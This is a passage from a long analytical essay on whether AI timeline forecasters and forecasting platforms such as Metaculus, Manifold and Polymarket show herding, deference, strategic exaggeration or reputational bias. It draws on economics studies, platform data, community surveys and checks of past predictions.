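They then ran the same test on forecasts that the Federal Reserve's economists prepare for its policymakers and publish only five years later. The economists showed a clear tendency to neglect the consensus on only three of 11 variables: consumer prices and two kinds of government spending. In the journal version, *Biased surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2026) still conclude that forecasters without strategic incentives don't show such biases.

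This is probably the best available comparison between forecasts made for the public and forecasts made in private, but it is imperfect. A large staff produces the Fed's forecast jointly, so individual overconfidence may cancel out within the group. The estimates are also less precise. For growth, the Fed's equivalent of the 0.57 points was 0.22, with a margin of error that included both zero and roughly 0.57.

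*Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, a study of how forecasters respond to information, found similar error patterns among people who don't describe themselves as professional forecasters. These people presumably have fewer clients to impress, so ordinary errors of judgement may explain some of the professionals' errors that seem strategic.

A randomized experiment could separate these explanations better. In *Frictions in Forecasting*, Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar designed one for a monthly survey of German financial experts. The researchers tell a random group of experts what share of participants gave lower growth forecasts than their own last time, to see whether this changes their next forecast. However, some experts may react because they learn from this information, not because they care how they look.

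### When the employer prefers one answer

The motives discussed so far widen or narrow the spread of forecasts, but critics of AI timelines usually allege a bias in one direction. Such a bias is well documented among stock analysts. An optimistic forecast can help an analyst's bank win business from the company she covers, or keep her on good terms with the company's managers. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Hong and Kubik, in which analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate but less optimistic analysts.

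Naming analysts may help them resist such conflicts of interest. Research by Lily Fang and Ayako Yasuda, which Marinovic and colleagues also cite, found that an analyst's personal reputation restrains her from giving in to them. If her forecasts were anonymous, a biased one would not hurt her reputation with outside readers, while her employer might still know what she had written. Competition also seems to reduce bias, since analysts became more biased when brokerages merged and fewer rivals covered the same company.

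Employees of an AI company, or of a group that campaigns for regulation, may face similar pressure if their employer benefits from forecasts of early dates. Someone whose reputation depends on dismissing AI may face pressure to forecast later ones. But an employer's interest doesn't always produce a bias. Laster and colleagues found no clear sign that a firm's industry affected whether its growth forecasts were high or low, though it is less obvious which industries would gain from such forecasts.

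### Distorted ranges

Many AI forecasters publish a range of dates or a full probability distribution, and they can distort the width of the range as well as its centre. Jia, Keppo and Satopää (2023), in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, modelled experts who want their forecasts to be close to one another's as well as to the truth. In the model, the experts report distributions that are too wide and have centres that are too similar.

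Suppose one forecaster privately expects AGI in 2035, give or take five years, and another expects it in 2045 with the same precision. If both herd, they might publish 2038 and 2042, each give or take eight years. A reader would think they mostly agree and are very unsure, when they disagree and are each fairly confident. On this account, wide ranges in AI forecasts may partly reflect a wish not to stand apart, though they can look like humility.

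If professionals exaggerate instead, readers will overestimate how much the forecasters disagree. Gemmi and Valchev used a model of strategic forecasting to estimate that the true beliefs of participants in the Philadelphia survey were 20% to 80% less spread out than their published forecasts. This estimate assumes that the model is right about why people exaggerate.

An inconsistency in a forecaster's own numbers is sometimes a sign that her headline prediction isn't what she believes. Clements notes that professional forecasters occasionally publish a single prediction that doesn't fit the probabilities they have assigned to different ranges. The same doubt arises about an AI forecaster whose headline date is 2029 but whose published distribution has a median of 2034, though she may be reporting her most likely year instead of her median.

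### How far AI forecasters resemble these professionals

AI forecasters face some of the same audiences as forecasters in economics and finance. A consultant or newsletter writer who correctly predicts an AI breakthrough can expect press attention and new clients, like the independent forecasters in the *Blue Chip* survey. A junior researcher who wants a job at a cautious institution is closer to the young stock analyst, for whom being wrong alone is dangerous. These cases suggest that established AI commentators tend to exaggerate, while people early in their careers tend to stay close to the views of their likely employers.

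The main difference between economic forecasters and AI commentators is how soon their forecasts can be checked. Stock analysts get a new result every quarter and *Blue Chip* forecasters get one every year, but an AI commentator can build a whole career on a predicted date for AGI before that date arrives. The delay weakens the reward for being correct, and that reward is what drives exaggeration in Laster and colleagues' model. It doesn't weaken the incentive to exaggerate for press attention, because journalists can reward an extreme forecast on the day it is published.

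Bernhardt and colleagues' test needs many outcomes, so slow resolution also rules it out for AGI dates. It could work for numerical AI questions that resolve quickly, such as benchmark scores or company revenues. If outcomes fell beyond the forecasts 40% of the time instead of 50%, the gap would reach twice its standard error after about 100 independent results. AI results tend to move together, so the real number would be higher.

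## Copying and independence on forecasting platforms

Forecasting sites record every forecast and when it was made, so researchers can look for copying without waiting for outcomes. If users copy the forecast displayed on the site, their own forecasts should cluster around it. But forecasts also cluster when users rely on the same evidence, and a site's records don't show what each person would have published without seeing the displayed forecast.

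### Whether forecasts bunch around the median

The main test for herding on Metaculus is *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, an analysis by Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Critics had suggested that many users enter the existing median to collect points, in which case a large crowd would know little more than a small one. Dillon examined 626 resolved yes-or-no questions with horizons of under a year, using only the first quarter of each question's life to limit the effect of news.

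For each question, Dillon measured the range that contains the middle half of the forecasts. If later users mostly enter the median, this range should shrink as they arrive. On average, it was 19 percentage points wide with two forecasters, 22 with four, and about 21 with eight, 16 and 32. He concluded that there is little noticeable herding, or at least that it doesn't increase with the number of forecasters.

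The test would probably have detected copying that became common as more people forecast on a question. Suppose nobody copied at first, but by the time 32 people had forecast, a fifth of them had entered the median as their own forecast. If opinions followed a bell curve, a range of 21 points would shrink to about 15. If only one in twenty had copied, the range would shrink to just under 20, a change that could easily go undetected in the data.

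The median's movements also suggest that later forecasters form their own judgments. It moved by about seven points on average when the number of forecasters doubled from eight to 16, and again from 16 to 32, and the direction of one move didn't predict the direction of the next. If newcomers had stayed close to the current median, then in a crowd that started at 50% but privately believed 70%, the median would have risen in small steps.

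Individual forecasts cluster at particular numbers. Charts that another user posted in reply to Dillon show that people strongly favour multiples of five, so a cluster at 60% may just reflect a preference for round numbers. But forecasts also clustered at the exact median when it was not a multiple of five. Some people probably copied it, though the charts may slightly overstate this because the median is often some forecaster's own number.

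### Anchoring on the first forecasts

Dillon's test can't detect herding that is as strong among early forecasters as among later ones. Suppose the middle half of independent forecasts would span 42 points, but each forecaster moves halfway from her own view towards the first forecast on the page. The middle half would then span about 21 points with either eight or 32 forecasters, which fits Dillon's figures as well as independence does.

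A change in Metaculus's rules could help separate the two explanations. In March 2020, Metaculus began hiding the community prediction until ten users had forecast. On questions opened after that, people could copy it only after the tenth forecast, so copying should have narrowed the range between eight and 16 forecasters. The range hardly changed in Dillon's sample, but he didn't separate older questions from newer ones, and at least one question in the sample was from January 2019.

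Early errors can also persist because people have them in common before they see anyone else's answer. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants gave their first estimates before any social interaction. The average error of a group's first estimates predicted its members' later errors more strongly than their own first errors did.

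Dillon's analysis does not cover forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because he excluded questions that ask for a date or a number and questions with horizons of more than a year. People have less evidence of their own on such questions and may rely more on the crowd.

### Good scores and useful forecasts

A good score doesn't mean that a forecaster improved the community prediction, and even a forecast that scores badly can improve it. Suppose five people forecast 80%, 85%, 90%, 92% and 95% for an event whose true chance is 70%. Ignoring the extra weight given to recent forecasts, the median is 90%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A sixth person who enters 5% has a much worse expected score of 0.63, but her forecast lowers the median to 87.5% and improves its expected score to 0.24.

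If the sixth person copies the median instead, she matches its 0.25 and leaves it at 90%. Her copy also makes the median harder to correct. When a seventh person enters 5%, the median stays at 90%, but it would have fallen without her copy.

An exploratory analysis in the Metaculus Journal, by a Metaculus employee, measured each user's contribution to the community prediction by recomputing the prediction without that user. More than 90% of contributions changed the prediction's Brier score by no more than 2%. But entering the exact community prediction sometimes changed the score by over 10%, for better or worse, apparently because doing so slowed the prediction's later movements.

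The average forecast improved the community prediction, but the average user made it slightly worse. Both can be true because prolific users supply many of the forecasts, and users who had answered at least 100 questions improved the prediction on average.

Forecasts closer to 0% or 100% than the crowd's also tended to help. This may be because people moderate their forecasts to avoid standing out. But the same pattern also appears among honest forecasters who each know only part of the evidence, because their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone.

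Users seemed to forecast closer to the community prediction as they gained experience. They may have learned to copy it, or they may have become more skilled, since good forecasters and good crowds tend to reach similar answers. The analysis included no statistical tests that could distinguish between these explanations.

A high rank is similarly hard to interpret. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus's old points leaderboard had done worse per question than the community prediction. They also recorded low commenting rates among those ten, which matters for independence because others can copy an unexplained number but can't check the evidence behind it. They note that an unexplained forecast of 100% from someone with a good record may suggest inside knowledge.

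### Hiding the community prediction

Metaculus initially hides the community prediction. In 2023 this period usually lasted two or three days, though it could last for weeks in tournaments. Users can also choose not to see the community prediction afterwards. Spot scores are normally based only on the forecast that stands when the community prediction appears, so copying it later can't improve them.

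In November 2021, Metaculus added a period to its tournaments during which the community prediction is hidden. The immediate reason was prize money. Metaculus calculated that a simple bot copying the community prediction would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. If the bot's maker had shared it with ten friends, their bots would almost certainly have taken most of the money. Metaculus decided against hiding the community prediction permanently because it also wants to give the public accurate forecasts.

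The supporting evidence is a simulation based on two past tournaments. It tested a bot that enters an uninformed forecast, such as 50%, then copies the community prediction once it appears. This bot would have finished in the bottom half if Metaculus had hidden the community prediction for 20% to 30% of each question's duration. So hiding the prediction makes copying less rewarding, but the simulation doesn't show whether it makes people's forecasts more independent.

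As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared Metaculus forecasts before and after the change. Researchers could start by comparing forecasts made just before and just after the community prediction appears, but people who forecast early may differ from those who wait. Metaculus could avoid this problem by randomly varying how long the prediction stays hidden.

Hiding the community prediction could have done little to prevent copying on the main AGI question, which opened in August 2020. Under the rule Metaculus had introduced that March, only the first ten of the question's roughly 1,900 forecasters would have had to answer without seeing the prediction.

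A hidden period also can't stop people from consulting the same chatbot. Spiro found no clear movement towards chatbots' answers after ChatGPT launched, but within the margin of error, the crowd could have closed up to about 7% of the gap between its forecasts and theirs. Copying would have been a mistake at the time, because the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.084 across Spiro's 568 questions, while the best of the three models scored 0.161 (lower is better). The temptation to copy is greater now that AI agents rank among the top forecasters.

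### Random bets on Manifold

Manifold shows traders the current price before they bet. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used this to test how long an arbitrary change in price would last. Their experiment covered 817 markets on subjects that included politics, sport and AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed bets in randomly chosen markets, raising the price by five percentage points in some and lowering it by five in others, and left the rest alone.

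The bets used to raise some markets and lower others contained no information, so well-informed traders should have reversed their effect. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at ten points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. A follow-up in markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

Some traders may have taken the price as evidence of what others knew, which is reasonable when they can't tell an informed bet from a random one. Others may not have bothered to correct the price, since the average market had only 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets. Neither explanation involves a wish to impress anyone. Rasooly and Rozzi quote one successful trader who called doing well on the site "somewhat of a badge of honour", but a person who wants that badge has a reason to correct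 a wrong price.

Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders, and in the 9% of markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus. Traders in the latter group could compare the price with an outside estimate. Access to that estimate makes Manifold harder to manipulate, but it also makes agreement between the two sites weaker evidence than it looks, because Manifold's traders may have taken their number from Metaculus.

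Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that wouldn't resolve by the end of 2025, and suspected that very long-run markets might be easier to manipulate. A market on whether AGI will arrive by 2040 would be one of these.

### How the AGI dates moved

Metaculus has two widely quoted questions about when AGI will arrive. One requires a single system that can do four specified tasks. The other sets a harder standard, and its estimate in December 2026 was April 2030.

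The forecast date on the easier question has moved a long way in both directions. Commenters on Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, said it was 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 by October 2021. By April 2022 it was 2036, after a rapid six-year fall that Leong attributed to recent AI papers. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it was a little over two years away (Leong 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*).

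The forecast for the more demanding question moved even further. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, published after the GPT-4 release, put the date at October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. The median was still 2031 in December 2024. A TechBullion article gave the median in 2026 as 2033, before the estimate fell again to 2030.

The large moves towards earlier dates came during periods of striking AI progress, as we would expect if forecasters respond to evidence. But people also share opinions about major releases, so the timing can't show whether the evidence or the opinions changed forecasters' minds. The moves towards later dates are more informative because they count against the idea that social pressure on Metaculus only pushes forecasts earlier. They don't rule out copying, which can move forecasts in either direction.

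Reversals can also be a sign of overreaction. If forecasters respond correctly to evidence, the squared changes in their probability should on average add up to the uncertainty they remove, where the uncertainty of a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecast that goes from 50% to 70% and back has squared changes that total 0.08, but has removed no uncertainty. One such swing could be an honest response to conflicting news. A pattern of them across many AI questions would suggest that forecasters overreact, but would not show whether they do so to impress anyone.

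It is harder to tell whether forecasts on other platforms moved with those on Metaculus after model releases, because the platforms seldom post the same question. For example, TechBullion reports the Metaculus date alongside a Kalshi probability of 40%, but the Kalshi figure concerns only OpenAI. News about the company could change that probability even if traders' views on AI progress stayed the same.

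### Newcomers and popular posts

A community prediction can move even if nobody changes her mind, because new people may join with different views. One commenter on Leong's 2022 post counted 354 forecasters on the easier AGI question, up from 284 a month earlier. Another noticed that about 60 had joined within a few days, and suspected that hype on the forum LessWrong and attention from the blog Slate Star Codex had brought them. This second commenter couldn't tell whether the newcomers had studied the evidence or were following the crowd, and mentioned in-group signalling as a reason for doubt.

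Any account of the newcomers' motives is speculation, but their number is known, and it was certainly large enough to affect the community prediction. Because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, changing that prediction substantially takes a number of new or updated forecasts roughly equal to the square root of the number of forecasters. For 354 forecasters that is about 19, and 70 had joined in a month.

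The more demanding question has about 1,900 forecasters today, so roughly 44 new or updated forecasts would be enough. A widely read essay could plausibly prompt that many. A cached copy of the question page on Longterm Wiki shows about 1,800 forecasters in February 2026, so newcomers may also have contributed to this year's changes.

Metaculus could determine whether newcomers caused each move in the forecast date by recalculating it using only people who had forecast both before and after. If the date still moved by six years, newcomers didn't cause the change, but if it hardly moved, the published date changed because different people were answering. No such breakdown appears to have been published for either AGI question.

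Metaculus has also tried to reduce the influence of people who stop paying attention. By default, it now withdraws a forecast that its author hasn't updated or reaffirmed for 10% of the question's lifetime. This works well for a one-year question, but the main AGI question is due to stay open for 179 years, so if the same default applies, a forgotten forecast could stand for almost 18 years.

### Large accounts

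On Metaculus, only a user's latest forecast counts, so nobody can gain influence by spending more. On a real-money market, a few rich or very active traders can do most of the trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of accounts on Polymarket accounted for 79% of the money traded. On Kalshi's political markets, 0.2% of users accounted for a similar share, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026).

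A handful of accounts could therefore set the price of an AI contract, but that wouldn't necessarily make the price less accurate. Kalshi's most active traders earned a return of 1.5% and showed no partisan pattern, while people who traded only once lost 56% of their stake. These figures come from political markets, and neither study shows who moved prices on AI questions. In a long-running AI market, informed traders would also be less willing to correct a large account's mistake because doing so would tie up their money.

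Polymarket's public transaction records also let people copy successful traders directly. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes a test of this in October 2026. Simulated trades made about $44 over 12 days, but real ones, which began partway through, lost about $3. The copied trades usually went through at a slightly worse price than the originals, by about a cent per share in the simulation. Copying carries no such financial penalty on Metaculus, the site whose AGI dates people quote most, where users can enter the community prediction as their own.

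## What AI forecasters say about deference and pressure

Forecasters who enter the median may know whether they are copying it or agree with it, which a site's records can't show. Some have said whose views they rely on, and others have described the pressure they feel or think they see. But anyone who adjusts her forecasts to make an impression may also adjust her account of them.

### Whom forecasters say they follow

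In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum answered a survey about whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second most and third most. The EA Forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The organisers recruited respondents through an EA Forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, and anyone could take part. The post warned that people may be treating one another's timelines as independent when they all come from the same ten or so people.

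The two most common answers, each at least twice as common as any of the rest, were the respondents' own independent views and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra had written a long report estimating when computers would be powerful enough to train human-level AI. Next came Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the AI Futures Project) and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar arguments, so these names represent fewer independent sources than it seems.

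An organiser was surprised that so many people named themselves, and suspected that people with independent views were keener to respond because it is "cool" to have one. A reader thought this could affect even anonymous answers, since people may not like to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own. One LessWrong user, who couldn't remember their answer, said they might have claimed an independent view when they mostly had intuitions picked up from the people around them.

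The survey probably understates how much people deferred to the leading names, because some of the people chosen less often may have deferred to them too. Cotra, one of those leading names, has since written that she now defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, because they have more hands-on experience with advanced AI. People who still rely on her timelines are therefore partly relying on those engineers.

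In a comment on the recruitment post, one person recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others, and the claim seemed to go back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. All of these forecasts may therefore have contained only one person's information. The commenter had forgotten the milestone but remembered that AI reached it about a year later.

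None of this shows that anyone felt pressure to agree. The survey also had no questions about how much deferring had changed people's forecasts, or in which direction. Its respondents were volunteers who answered a month before ChatGPT launched.

### How one opinion gets counted several times

Members of these forums often distinguish between two kinds of belief. Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people disagree with you, though you can still use their arguments. Many people call this an *inside view*. An *all-things-considered view* also takes into account what other people believe and how much you trust their judgement.

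For example, Aird thinks that a permanent dystopia could plausibly be more likely than human extinction, and that it deserves more attention. Most people who have studied such risks don't seem to agree, so his all-things-considered view is closer to theirs. He bases his career decisions on that view, but still tells people his independent impression, partly to avoid information cascades.

It matters which view people publish. Suppose Ed's research points to AGI in 2030, while Fay's and Gus's point to 2050. If all three publish their inside views, the average forecast is about 2043.

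Now suppose they publish all-things-considered views instead. Ed goes first and says 2030. Fay averages his date with hers and says 2040. Gus thinks Ed and Fay reached their dates independently, so he averages 2030, 2040 and his own 2050, and also gets 2040. The average of the published dates is now about 2037. Ed's research makes up two-thirds of that average instead of one-third, because Fay's and Gus's forecasts include it too. The three also seem to agree more than they do, since their dates span 10 years instead of 20. If Ed's research had pointed to 2070, the same process would have made the average too late.

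Some forecasters publish probabilities close to their inside view, which is what they would believe without deferring to anyone. One EA Forum user, who gave a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, said their published probabilities are usually closer to this view. Taking other people's views into account would make this user's median somewhat later but also raise their probability of very early dates.

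This practice can make an honest forecaster look insincere. Suppose Nora's inside view is 60%, but she saves for retirement as if the chance were 30%, because most people she respects give lower numbers. Someone who compares her forecast with her savings might accuse her of posing, even though she is only following Aird's advice. But a person who wants attention can also call a startling number an inside view to avoid defending it as a considered judgement.

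The two views are also hard to keep separate. Several commenters on Aird's post expected them to blend over time. A commenter on the recruitment post argued that people who think a technical argument has persuaded them are often just deferring to the person who made it. They may also have heard only one side, since people tend to pass on the arguments that support their own conclusions.

People can also overreact to forecasters they distrust. Another commenter called this "anti-deference". In their example, AI safety researchers hear the AI critic Gary Marcus say that current methods can't produce AGI, and become more confident that AGI is coming soon.

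### Accusations in both directions

The best-known accusation of bias towards early dates is Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor argues that people who promise that AI will arrive soon can raise money more easily, because their projects seem more valuable. Her main example is the Human Brain Project. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the EU gave it €1.3 billion. Taylor says many people considered it a failure by 2013.

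Taylor also argued that AI researchers discourage criticism. When Marcus pointed out weaknesses in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, some researchers told him to propose an alternative or to raise his objections within the field instead of in the press. Taylor thought that if critics can speak only when they have their own plan for building AGI, the public will keep hearing that AGI is near. But Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she quoted, replied that she had taken him slightly out of context. He was more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon.

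Scott Alexander objected that someone could write an equally persuasive essay arguing for a bias towards late dates. He also objected to using the words "scam" and "lie" when the reasoning might be honest but unconsciously biased. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who expected AI soon worked at nonprofits. Another reader thought that nonprofits and academics had even more reason to exaggerate, because more people seek their advice if a new technology seems dangerous.

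Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates without lying. She accepted that there was also some pressure towards mainstream opinion, which at the time favoured later dates, but said this didn't cancel the pressures she had described. That is true, but it means her essay can't show which way forecasts lean overall. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would be better evidence than either side's examples.

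Other readers thought that wanting to seem respectable pushed AI researchers towards late dates for AGI. One pointed out that several of the field's most famous members, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had publicly said AGI was far away. This reader thought researchers associated early dates with hype and feared losing credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, as had happened before.

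Kokotajlo has argued that information cascades are one of the main reasons people's timelines are as late as they are, at least in his own community. He offered two pieces of evidence and called both weak. When he polled readers of one of his posts, their inside-view dates were notably earlier than their all-things-considered dates. He also said that people who expect AGI within 15 years often keep quiet about it or are evasive about their reasons, because they worry that their arguments could help someone build it sooner. He added that the public tends to see early dates as crazier, so people who believe them face more stigma.

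The poll shows that deferring made these readers' dates later, but not that it made them less accurate. The readers may have been right to give weight to people who expected AGI later. This would be a cascade only if those people had also been deferring to others. The person arguing with Kokotajlo feared a cascade towards early dates, because Kokotajlo treated 20 years as a long time to wait for AGI when few people had published a solid case for that view. The two agreed to give timelines in numbers instead of calling them "short" or "long".

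In 2025, a LessWrong user asked whether *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, used a date its writers really believed or one meant to scare people. Kokotajlo, the lead author, replied that he had believed it would happen that soon. A co-author explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It later moved to 2028, but changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. Another author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2031. The co-author said they had not explicitly considered how well an early date would spread, but had given some weight to telling people that things could change very soon. Persuasion may therefore have played a small part in the choice of date, along with reluctance to rewrite the draft.

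People also accuse prominent sceptics and company leaders of protecting their brands. LeCun once told Marcus to stop "making a career" of criticising deep learning without offering practical alternatives. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that many people accused him of falling for AI company leaders' hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Predicting an early date would embarrass a well-known sceptic, and predicting a late one would be costly for a chief executive who has raised billions. But both may have chosen their careers because of what they already believed.

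Most of these stories are easy to reverse. In a debate about why AI experts gave higher estimates of AI risk than superforecasters, one EA Forum user said that the experts' jobs and status depended on the risk being high. Another replied that AI developers' profits and status depended on it being low, and that the first user's argument could also apply to experts on nuclear war or climate change.

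*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an analysis by the research group AI Impacts of 65 public predictions of human-level AI, found almost no relationship between people's ages and how soon they expected it (a correlation of −0.017). This does not fit the popular story that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, which would mean that older people expect it sooner.

### Public statements and surveys

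If people who speak publicly exaggerate in one direction, their predicted dates should differ from those that similar people give in surveys. AI Impacts compared each of seven surveys with public predictions by people in similar fields, such as AI researchers or futurists. For three surveys, it could give only a range for the public predictions, and the survey median fell inside that range. For the other four, the survey median was 2 years earlier than the public median in one case and 7, 11 and 23 years later in the others.

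These four differences average about ten years, or about five without the largest, which comes from a category with very few public predictions. AI Impacts calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous". It probably understates the gap, because surveys often asked for the year by which AI was as likely as not to exist, while someone who said publicly that AI would exist by 2050 may have expected it well before then.

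An older comparison also found later dates in surveys than in public statements, but AI Impacts criticised it because the statements were mostly recent and the survey data came from a single 1973 poll. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a 2013 post written for the researcher Kaj Sotala, gives the poll's results. Of 63 experts, 17 expected human-level AI within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. All six public predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' collection put human-level AI less than 30 years away. This suggests a larger gap than the recent comparison does, but six predictions are a very small sample.

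Selection could explain these gaps even if nobody misreported a belief. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others will have no reason to. If each person expects AI in the middle of a decade, the median of all ten dates is 2050, but the median of the five published dates is 2025.

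People who expect AI soon also worry about it more, so they have more reason to write about it, and publishers may prefer alarming books. People also tend to state opinions they think others don't share, which should put both very early and very late predictions into print. These effects are weaker in surveys, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and answering takes far less effort than writing a book. AI Impacts estimates that publication biases like these make the median public prediction less than ten years too early.

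But surveys are also usually anonymous. The gap could therefore come from selection, from people exaggerating when they give their names, or from both.

A survey of AI researchers is still subject to selection bias if the field attracts optimists. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people are more likely to become AI researchers if they already expect fast progress, and more likely to specialise in AGI if they think it is feasible soon. In public statements since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Part of that difference could be due to AGI researchers' expertise.

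AGI researchers gave similar dates in public and in surveys, although they are the group critics would most readily accuse of hype. The median date was 2033 in their public statements, and 2031 and 2040 in the two surveys that covered mainly AGI researchers. So most of them probably believed the early dates they gave in public.

The wording of a question can also matter far more than whether the answer is public. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. If public speakers and survey respondents have even slightly different milestones in mind, their forecasts could easily differ by ten years.

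Organisers can also select for certain views. A critic of one poll of AI safety specialists complained that the organisers had invited people partly because of their views, given them memos by prominent insiders to read first, and then presented the results as what the field's leaders believed. Even if it were anonymous, such a poll could exaggerate how many people had reached the same conclusion independently.

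Readers hear about some forecasts much more than others. In the 2025 discussion of *AI 2027*, one LessWrong user said that most people they knew with fairly early timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. The person who had questioned the authors' sincerity was surprised, because they had heard almost entirely from people worried about the next few years. The first user agreed that coverage favoured very early dates, but thought this was partly reasonable, because governments would need to act immediately if those dates were right. People who judge a community by its most famous forecast may therefore accuse it of a bias most of its members don't have.

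### The cost of changing one's mind

AI forecasters have changed their timelines repeatedly since early 2025, and some have described how it felt or how people reacted. In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, said that AGI was about ten years away. According to Fortune (2025), he described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions. The head of one company wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. There is no sign that the reaction harmed Karpathy.

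Two months later, Karpathy, who had called AI agents "slop", was calling them "alien tools" that were transforming his profession, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts. He had changed his mind about a product, but not necessarily about the date of AGI. Wiblin himself recorded a video about why many experts had later timelines than a year before, but opinion was already shifting back by the time he released it.

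These reversals show that people can change their timelines in public, in either direction. But changing one's mind is easier when everyone else is doing the same, so the reversals are weak evidence of how hard it is to do alone.

People who warn about AI expect their reputations to suffer if they predict early dates that turn out wrong. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that critics "routinely mock" them for predicting that AGI is imminent. Most of those interviewed said their timelines had become slightly later over the past year. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". The argument that advanced AI would be dangerous doesn't depend on when it arrives, though a critic might call Russell's response face-saving.

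Forecasters may also welcome a change in their timelines. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that his had lengthened by about a year, and that this was "really nice, psychologically" after several years of their getting shorter. For someone who fears AGI, relief at a later date may outweigh some embarrassment.

More recently, people have admitted that their predicted dates were too late. Todd wrote in October 2026 that he had underestimated the rate of progress. The following month, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. Such admissions may be fairly easy for people who have long argued that AI matters, because having underestimated progress makes their main argument look stronger. A sceptic who moved to an earlier date would have to concede more.

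All these accounts come from people who were willing to speak, and most of them already had an audience. A commenter on Taylor's essay described someone in a weaker position, a student who hopes to become a government policy analyst and may keep an unpopular opinion to herself for fear that it could count against her. She also can't safely say under her own name that she is hiding her views, because future employers would then know she has something to hide.

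## Whether past errors match the alleged motives

Enough AI forecasts can now be checked against events to test the accusations of bias. If company leaders hype their products, they should have predicted faster progress than occurred. So should AI safety researchers, if predicting early dates raises their standing in their community. Academics and generalist forecasters who fear ridicule should have underestimated progress.

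Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of his fellow panellists, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

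Todd's results for leaders and generalists fit the accusations. The results for safety researchers are harder to interpret, because their forecasts were too high on some measures and too low on others.

### Leaders who were months early

Todd estimates that things company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the figure at Anthropic was closer to 50%, though a minority of teams had reached 90%.

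Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blogger who had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, judged it only partly wrong. The forecast seems to have come true at Anthropic within about four months of the later deadline, but it looks worse if Amodei meant the whole software industry.

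An enthusiast could easily make an error of that size without trying to impress anyone. Amodei's later statements are better evidence of a reputational motive. That autumn he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and when the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he replied "on many teams". In March he could only predict the figure, but by autumn he could have checked it. Redwood Research points out that he had an incentive to suggest his prediction was right, but thinks he may have had only a vague sense of the number.

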